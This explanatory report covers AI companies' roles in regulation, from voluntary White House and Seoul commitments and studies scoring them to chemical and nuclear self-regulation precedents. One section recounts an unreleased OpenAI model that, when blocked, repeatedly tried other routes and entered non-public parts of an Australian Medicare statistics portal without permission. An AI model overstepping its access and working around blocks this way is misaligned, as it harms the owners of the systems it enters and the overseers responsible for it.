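# How AI companies help implement regulation and make voluntary safety commitments

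## Why governments rely on what AI companies know

Companies that build the most capable AI models also help governments regulate those models. They advise ministers and legislators, help draft technical codes, sign safety pledges, open models to government testers and report accidents. Some of this help is voluntary and some is legally required. Governments want it because the companies have most of the knowledge needed to regulate the models. Governments also have reason to be wary of it, because the companies profit from the models and bear the cost of the rules.

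An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, rather than from instructions written line by line. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the companies with a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

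### What a developer knows and a regulator does not

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a transaction knows much more than the other. In AI, this gap starts with how models are developed. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its code, so even its developer has to test it. But the developer can test it first and for longest, and can test versions that nobody else has.

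An AI developer knows which unreleased models it has, how capable they are, and what work they do inside the company, such as writing the company's software or running experiments with a connection to the internet. It also knows what data it used for training, which an outsider cannot reconstruct from the finished model, and it has the results of its internal tests, including those it chose not to publish.

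A developer also knows its own security weaknesses, including how a thief might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and which tricks still get past the safeguards. In this case it has a good reason for secrecy, since a full public list would help attackers. Finally, the company keeps logs of what its AI agents have done. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. When an agent does something nobody intended, the log may be the only clear record of it.

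### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 incident in Australia involved nearly all of this hidden knowledge. On 18 June (already 19 June in Australia), OpenAI researchers had an unreleased internal model look into public spending on medicines. The model ran without the safeguards usual in released ones. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the model was repeatedly blocked, tried other routes and got into parts of a government website it had no permission to enter. The site was a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and the model read both public and non-public files.

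Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Nobody, including OpenAI, seems to have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the government.

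The government then added to the delay. OpenAI's email, which described a "security vulnerability", went to a mailbox for tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", since the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. But he called OpenAI's delay in reporting it "utterly unacceptable". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry the company had waited because it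 wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Kwon said the company had learned to report sooner, even with partial information, and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

That admission matters more than the delay, because Services Australia owned the server that was broken into and still did not notice. It learned of the break-in from a message sent by the company responsible. At the time of the October hearing, the government was still only considering a duty to report such incidents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome one.

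Another difficulty, illustrated by the 54 days at the start, is that a company does not automatically know what is in its own logs. By early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models that searched about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The UK's AI Security Institute, which other countries treat as the model for government testing of frontier AI, has £66 million a year, according to the legal research institute LawAI (2026). That would pay for about six months of OpenAI's search at its daily rate. LawAI also identifies pay as an obstacle for the new German institute, because public salaries are far below what AI experts earn in industry. Even with a legal right to every log, a regulator would therefore struggle to pay for the computing and expertise needed to search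 them.

Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's American policy work, concluded from the summer's incidents at several developers that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and access to information about how companies use models internally. The Australian case supports this, although the breach came to light through a voluntary report. A duty to report would have shortened the 29 days, but it would have done little about the 54 days unless companies also had a duty to look for breaches.

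### The parts a company can play

"Working with industry" covers several activities that are worth separating, because the reasons for trusting a company in one do not apply to another.

- As an adviser, a company tells officials and legislators what models can do and which rules are workable.
- As a co-author of rules, it helps to draft a code or standard that will later apply to itself, as happened with the EU's Code of Practice.
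- As a signatory, it puts its name to a pledge or code and stakes its reputation on keeping it.
- As a supplier of access, it lets a government body examine a model, often before release. Unless a law settles the matter, the company decides how much the examiners see.
- As a reporter of incidents, it tells authorities when something has gone wrong.
- As a lobbyist, it presses for the rules it would prefer, or against having any.

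Kwon's appearance in Sydney mixed at least three of these. Kwon accounted for an incident, advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites from AI agents, and stated the company's position on a law that parliament might pass. The advice was probably sound, but it also moved part of the burden from the company whose agent broke in to the website owners. An official who needs the company's expertise cannot easily separate its advice from its interests.

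### Four ideas from the study of regulation

Scholars named most of these arrangements long before frontier models existed. In self-regulation, an industry's companies make their own rules. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes it as companies joining together to regulate their collective action by setting a standard code of conduct, to avoid a common threat or provide a common good. The common threat is often a bad reputation. Jennifer Nash, who studied American trade associations, observed that environmental codes appeared in industries that citizens and government saw as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

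*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, uses "co-regulation" to mean self-regulation by an industry association that the government oversees or ratifies. It distinguishes this from "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and breaking them is punishable by law. In AI policy, "co-regulation" now usually covers both, with the law setting the goal and companies helping to write or carry out the details. The book is better known for its pyramid of responses, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines to revoking a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works best when everyone knows the regulator can use the most severe penalties.

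Regulators can use management-based regulation when they know too little to write specific rules. It requires a company to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and show that it follows the plan, rather than prescribing a technology, such as a particular filter, or a result, such as a maximum level of emissions. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who defined it in a 2003 article of that name, argue for this approach where companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and where results are hard to measure. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. A developer's safety framework is a plan of this kind, since it describes how the developer will test for severe risks and respond to them. However, a regulator who could not have written the plan may also be unable to judge whether it is good.

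Regulatory capture is the bending of rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated industry. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic source on the idea though it does not rely on the term, argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can hand out subsidies, keep out new competitors and hold up prices. A few companies gain a great deal from this, while the cost falls on a large public whose members each lose too little to organise. Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks and on the licensing of occupations. Capture requires neither bribery nor ignorance among officials, but an industry can influence officials more easily when they depend on it for facts. How far this has happened with AI rules is a question of evidence, and the answer differs from one rule to the next.

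### Two companies and one promise

Competition can push a company to break a safety promise that it made sincerely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Companies A and B have each promised to hold back a new model for three months of safety testing. The market is worth 20, and they share it equally if they release together. If one company skips testing while its rival waits, it earns 14 and leaves the rival 6. Testing costs a company 2. Each untested model also brings an expected loss of 3 to each company, because an accident would damage trust in all AI companies.

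If both keep the promise, each earns 10 − 2 = 8. If both break it, each earns 10 − 3 − 3 = 4, so both prefer the first outcome. But A earns 3 more by breaking the promise, whatever B does. When B keeps it, A earns 8 by keeping it and 14 − 3 = 11 by breaking it. When B breaks it, A earns 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. B faces the same choice, so both break the promise and earn 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes a point about real industries that rests on the same structure: the whole industry often bears the cost of a failure to self-regulate, while the company that failed bears only a part.

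Outside pressure changes what the companies earn, and the effect depends on the kind of pressure. In the first case, a legislature promises to pass a strict law, which would cost each company 5, if either breaks the pledge. In the second, an inspector checks each company and fines it only if it cheats, with an expected fine of 5. The table gives A's earnings in each case.

| Outside pressure | B keeps, A keeps | B keeps, A breaks | B breaks, A keeps | B breaks, A breaks |
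|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Threat of a law that costs both companies 5 | 8 | 6 | −4 | −1 |
| Inspection with an expected fine of 5 for the cheat | 8 | 6 | 1 | −1 |

Under the threat of a law, company A does best to keep the promise if company B keeps it. If B breaks it, the law is coming anyway, so A does best to break it too. Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and a rumour that B has cut its testing short could be enough to make A do the same. Under inspection, A does best to keep the promise whatever B does.

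The less a regulator knows, the harsher its penalties must be to have the same effect, and very harsh penalties are hard to pass and impose. The expected fine for breaking a promise is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, and here it has to exceed 3. An inspector who catches half of all broken promises therefore needs a fine above 6, while one who catches a tenth needs a fine above 30.

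Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them reasons to cooperate that are absent from a single round, at least when each can see what the other does. They also differ in how much they would lose from an accident. If a company's expected loss from its own untested model were 7 instead of 3, it would keep the promise without outside pressure.

The threat of enforcement can make a company's promises more credible, but it can also discourage the company from sharing the information a government needs to check whether it has kept them. LawAI's discussion of the planned German AI security institute notes that developers may withhold access to unreleased models if they suspect that a scientific partner could become a regulator or pass what it learns to one. LawAI therefore suggests keeping confidential findings about particular developers from the agencies that enforce the law.

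A threat can influence AI companies even if it isn't written into AI law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls the resulting arrangement voluntary "in name only". That description rests on an inference about OpenAI's motives, though the order of events is consistent with it.

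### What the chemical industry found

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct, is one of the best-studied cases of self-regulation without penalties. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the industry had risen from 40% to 58% over the 1980s, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The association, which had about 180 member companies, made accepting the code a condition of membership.

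The code listed more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. Companies assessed themselves once a year and submitted the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders, but by the time King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a company for failing to meet the code.

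King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The effect was modest, with members falling behind by 0.045 a year on a scale where the typical spread between companies (one standard deviation) was about 0.4.

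The shortfall was also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past. That test is weak because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not help members improve faster. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but the faster pace after 1990 came mainly from companies outside the programme.

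A later, longer study reached a similar conclusion about pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year.

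The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a different result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a cut of 69%. This is the best evidence in favour of Responsible Care, but it is fragile. In the raw figures, member plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 per 100 a year against 1.12. The benefit appears only after a statistical correction for dangerous plants being more likely to join, and it is significant only at the lenient 10% level. The model also implies that, without the programme, member plants would have had more accidents of the kinds the code covers than accidents of all kinds. That is impossible, so the size of the estimated reduction is less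 believable than its direction.

Their explanation for the split between accidents and pollution is still persuasive. An explosion costs a company a great deal in liability and insurance, and closer attention from managers can prevent many explosions cheaply. Cutting pollution requires investment in new equipment, and the company gains little from releasing less of a chemical that the law does not limit. In the two-company example's terms, the accident pledge covered a harm that fell mostly on the company. AI developers are likely to keep safety promises that serve their own interests, such as protecting model weights from thieves, and to need outside support to keep those that protect other people.

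### What the nuclear industry did differently

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, some from other utilities, to inspect each plant and report to its management. In a detailed case study published as a book in 1994, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on his work to contrast INPO with Responsible Care. Researchers can't compare INPO members with non-members, as they did in the chemical industry, because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO.

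King and Lenox list three differences. INPO dealt with fewer companies. Government regulation of the electricity business reduced competition between utilities, so a utility that spent time on safety did not lose customers to one that didn't. INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency with power over the plants, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

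This arrangement also partly solves the problem LawAI raises about confidential access. Utilities could be fairly open with INPO's inspectors because the inspectors were colleagues, and had to take them seriously because the commission could step in. King and Lenox hypothesize that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be fair and knowledgeable enough to catch cheating.

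Outside checks without penalties may not be enough. From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to be certified by an independent third party. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares 1,460 chemical plants between 1995 and 2010 and finds that the change had no statistically significant effect on accidents. The comparison doesn't cover pollution, which certification might still have reduced.

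### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Frontier AI has few companies, like the nuclear industry, but they compete as hard as chemical companies do. A small group can easily monitor one another and reach agreement, but each company has a great deal to gain from releasing first. AI developers also compete across borders, which neither the chemical association nor INPO had to manage, and an American inspector has no authority over a laboratory in China.

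Nuclear inspectors could use the same checklist for years because reactors change slowly and their dangers were fairly well understood by 1979. AI developers replace their models within months, and a test that was hard for one generation may reveal nothing about the next. Nuclear regulators could also revoke a plant's licence, and they had engineers who could read its records. Few governments have comparable powers and staff for AI.

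The largest difference between the chemical industry and AI is in measurement. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was not working because a federal law had, since 1987, required every sizeable plant to report its toxic releases to a public register. They warn that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". AI has no such register, so an outsider would have trouble finding out if developers' safety pledges were failing as Responsible Care's pollution code did. The chemical register also suggests that governments can narrow the information gap by law. Chemical companies knew their emissions and the public did not, until Congress required the companies to publish the figures.

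## The 2023 White House commitments and how well companies kept them

Leading AI companies made their first major promises to a government in July 2023, and without a public register, outsiders have had trouble checking them. In May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the risks of AI. Two months later, those four companies made eight commitments to the White House, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a smaller chatbot developer. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024.

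The companies said they would follow the three-page commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring them, although President Joe Biden called them "real" and "concrete". Even the chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, required companies to assess themselves each year.

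### What the companies promised

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects the wording of all eight commitments, some of which are much more precise than others.

The companies' most detailed safety promise was to red-team every major release within scope, using both their own staff and independent experts. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The companies listed the dangers to look for: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; hacking; the effects of connecting a model to tools and physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination. But they didn't specify how much testing they would do, so a company that hired two experts for an afternoon could say it had kept the promise.

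Companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information with each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. They also agreed to set up or join a forum for developing safety standards.

The promise to protect model weights is the most concrete of the eight. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without its developer's safeguards. Companies said they would keep the weights in a secure environment and give access only to staff whose job required it. They also promised a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee planning a theft, matching the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. The promise covered proprietary and unreleased weights, so for companies like Meta, which publishes the weights of its leading models, it stopped applying once they released a model's weights.

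Companies also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They could do so through new bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.

The companies promised watermarks (hidden signals that software can detect) or provenance data (a record of how a file was made) for images and audio, along with tools for checking whether their own system had produced a file. The commitment did not cover text. It applied only to systems launched after a company had developed its watermark, so each company could decide when the commitment took effect.

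Companies also agreed to publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests, as far as they could do so responsibly. This was the only commitment to give the public regular information about the models.

The other two commitments are very loose. Companies committed "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. They also said they would support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, help students and workers benefit from AI, and help citizens understand it.

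The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they would never have required a company to red-team a new model if its models always came slightly behind the best on the market. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the test to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

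### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. They counted only evidence that a company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The full team of four settled the rest by discussion. Random answers would agree about half the time, so their initial scoring was far better than guesswork but still involved a lot of judgement.

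Google's result for protecting model weights shows the method at work. The commitment has three indicators:

- **Secure storage.** The company must describe controls specific to model weights, so general good practice in cybersecurity does not count. The scorers found nothing about weights in what Google had published on training its Gemini models, and gave 0.
- **Insider threats.** They found no clear sign of a detection programme covering Gemini, and gave 0.
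- **Limited access.** Google had described access controls that let in only staff with a business need, and they gave 1.

That is 1 out of 3, or 33%. Over all 30 indicators Google earned 23 marks, or 76.7%.

The mark for limited access looks generous, given that Cohere got 0 after saying that only employees who needed access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools had it. The scorers' reason was that protecting infrastructure is different from protecting weights. Scoring on red-teaming was also uneven. Google lost a mark because its red-teaming did not cover the use of tools, while Anthropic got the same mark with a justification that does not mention tools either. One mark changes a company's total by only 3.3 percentage points, so such decisions could change the order of companies with similar scores but could not close the gap between the top and the bottom.

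### What the scores were

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of Wang and colleagues' paper at AIES, an academic conference on AI and ethics. The abstract gives 54%, and other versions of the paper give 52% or 53%.

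| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | None, unless Palantir counts |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 14 companies |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Anthropic |
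| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Google |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None |

The two figures for model weights differ because Palantir, which mainly sells software that runs other companies' models, is scored in two ways. In the abstract, Palantir is one of 11 companies out of 16 that scored zero, and the average is 17%. In the detailed tables, it gets full marks because the commitment hardly applies to it, which raises the average to 22.9%. With Palantir at zero, the 16 companies earned 8 of 48 possible marks. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, and Amazon and Google one each.

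Automatic marks also explain much of the high score for watermarking. Eight companies received all four marks because none of their leading models produced images or audio. The eight companies with such models still averaged about 84%, the best result on any commitment. Without the automatic marks for watermarking, the overall average would fall from 53% to 50%.

The average score of 34% for rewarding outside reports is probably too low. Companies had promised either to create a new bounty or to include AI in an existing programme, but the rubric required both for full marks. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta got half marks for extending existing programmes, although the commitment required nothing more. If either action had been enough for full marks, the average would have been 50%.

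Companies did best at publishing information that also helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five published safety tests for severe risks such as help with weapons. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, showed a similar pattern, with better results on accidents than on pollution.

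The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership could earn a company two marks, or 6.7 percentage points, which explains only a small part of the gap. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September, but this seems to reflect the same gap between Forum members and other companies. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average.

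### Broken promise or unpublished practice?

A zero in this study means the scorers found no adequate public document. The company may have broken its promise, kept it without telling anyone, or published the evidence somewhere obscure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment to public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. Companies also have good security reasons to say little about model weights.

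Emails from the same winter allow a partial check of the study's findings. On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, began asking signatories what they had done to meet each commitment, for a report planned for February. The signatories' replies arrived in January, just after the study's cut-off, and several described practices that the study had not credited.

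The study gave Amazon a zero for red-teaming by outsiders. Amazon (2025) told the center it had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for deception by models. The study gave Stability AI a zero for internal red-teaming because its documents did not separate internal from external work. The company told the center it had set up an internal programme in June 2024, six months before the cut-off.

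The clearest case is Inflection, which scored 0 out of 3 on protecting weights because it had described restrictions on access to data and code but not to weights. Inflection replied that it encrypted its weights in storage and in transit, and that only authorised staff who had passed additional background checks could handle them. If Inflection had published this a month earlier, it would probably have scored 2, the same as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

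These replies do not prove that the companies kept their promises, because nobody verified them and the companies knew that the center would use them to judge their progress. But the study's high scores also rest on companies' own statements, so Inflection's 0% and OpenAI's 67% on weights may differ largely because of what each company had put on its website.

Palantir said that most of the commitments were for developers of foundation models (large models on which other products are built), which was not its main business, and that it had followed the spirit of the commitments. Wang and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend that future commitments fit each company's role, but a company risks little by signing commitments that mostly do not apply to it.

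Google and OpenAI sent long lists of activities, some only loosely related to the relevant promise. Google cited its contributions to a government pilot that gives researchers AI resources, and to public guidance and safety benchmarks, as evidence that it shared information about risks. OpenAI cited case studies of customers such as the jobs site Indeed and the drug company Moderna as evidence that it helped citizens understand AI. OpenAI had a better answer on sharing with governments, because it had given the American and British AI safety institutes early access to a research version of its o1 model. Microsoft's email covered only a separate pledge about AI in elections, which the center had also asked about.

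Wang and colleagues give several reasons for scoring companies on disclosure anyway. The companies made their promises in public, had spoken in favour of transparency, and could raise their scores by publishing more. Every indicator on protecting weights was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could also disclose something without helping thieves. The commitments were also meant to earn public trust, and safeguards that nobody outside the company knows about can do little to earn it.

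This is a good argument for making companies disclose what they do, but a weaker one for treating a low score as a broken promise. The study establishes that, 17 months after the first signatures, the public could not tell whether most of the signatories were protecting their model weights, but it cannot establish how many promises companies broke.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, at a single date, whereas King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. A high score may therefore reflect what a company would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the business practices of the July 2023 group fitted the commitments better. Stability AI created its internal red-teaming programme and hired its first chief information security officer after it signed. The commitments may have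 prompted these changes, but a growing company might have made them anyway.

### How little a company could do and still comply

Some companies may have scored well despite poor practice. The scorers gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company also did something that undermined them, and they did not use journalists' findings. OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is an example. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published around the first anniversary of the commitments, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of the model in one week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. OpenAI told the Brennan Center that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the same model. Both accounts could be true. Because the companies had promised no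 minimum amount of testing, even a rushed week would not clearly have broken the commitment.

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that most were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, had bug bounties but did not pay for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for including them. OpenAI's letter mentions rewards of $200 to $20,000 for vulnerabilities in its "systems", which could mean the models or only the software around them.

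The two assessments do agree about self-replication, which the companies had named as a danger to examine. Neither Stein-Perlman nor Wang and colleagues found evidence that Microsoft or Meta tested for it. Meta replied that it did not test for self-replication specifically, but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be a precursor. This commitment was specific enough for an outsider to identify a gap and get a direct answer, which would not have been possible with a commitment as vague as "advancing privacy".

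Supporters of the commitments told Transformer that they were quicker and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see possible rules tried out. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president of public policy at Amazon, said they had been a foundation for later work with governments. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not think governments could rely on voluntary testing indefinitely, and said that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

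Wang and colleagues propose a more modest remedy, in which future commitments would state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that each company report publicly on its actions after six months. They point to a web page where Anthropic listed its commitments beside the steps it had taken. Such a page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the steps were adequate.

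### After the change of administration

After returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had placed binding requirements on some developers. The commitments were the companies' own promises, and Wang and colleagues note that they survived the order's repeal. They were written to last until regulations on the same issues take effect. In a reply to the Brennan Center eight days after the inauguration, Amazon still described its work on safety and security as "in line with those commitments".

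The companies had made their promises to the Biden administration, which said in 2023 that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". After it left office, no other body had that job. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had turned the promise to share information with government into formal agreements, both with the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025). Nine of the sixteen signatories had also made newer promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

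## The Seoul commitments and the safety rules companies write for themselves

Companies had promised the White House that they would test for certain dangers, but they did not agree to do anything in particular if they found one. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each agreed to set a limit on how much risk they would accept, publish that limit, and hold back any model whose risk they could not keep below it.

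### What the companies promised

Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu in China. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

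In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies repeated all eight White House promises as "current best practices" and added new ones. They would:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they reduced it, and explain how they chose them;
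- explain how they would keep risks below the thresholds, and what they would do if a model crossed one;
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below the thresholds.

Each company had to set this out in a published safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The promise to hold a model back is much stronger than anything in the White House commitments. But each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". The companies also kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they publicly explained why. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders would be involved in checking them. The text names no body to monitor the promises and no penalty for breaking them.

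### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. By March 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, also listed Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. xAI had published only a draft by then and finished it late, in August.

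METR's index for December 2025 lists the same twelve companies. It also lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, bringing the total to eight of the twenty signatories.

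The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among nine leading AI companies, but in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, neither had a published framework. The commitments covered only frontier models, so a company that had stopped building them could argue that it had nothing to write about, but that argument does not apply to Mistral or Zhipu.

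### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules, which a company usually applies in five steps.

1. The company chooses the kinds of harm it will watch for, known as risk domains. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.
2. In each domain it describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards.
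3. It evaluates its models to find out whether they have reached the threshold or are close to it.
4. If a model has reached the threshold, the company puts the required safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights from thieves, and others, such as filters, stop people from misusing the model.
5. Someone with authority reads the results and decides whether the company can continue training the model or release it.

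Anthropic's 2025 threshold for biological weapons was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use them. A careless evaluation can miss this ability, so testers try to get the model's best performance, for example by letting it reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its public record of policy changes that some of its early evaluations lacked these basic techniques.

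METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks on nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
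| Tests designed to bring out full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Oversight of compliance | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | None |

All twelve companies wrote down how they would change their rules, but only seven committed to looking for a model's full abilities. The table also makes some companies' rules look stronger than they are, because METR records whether an element is present and not how firm it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development.

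### One threshold from test to release

OpenAI applied all five steps to GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three risk domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability in one of them needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development.

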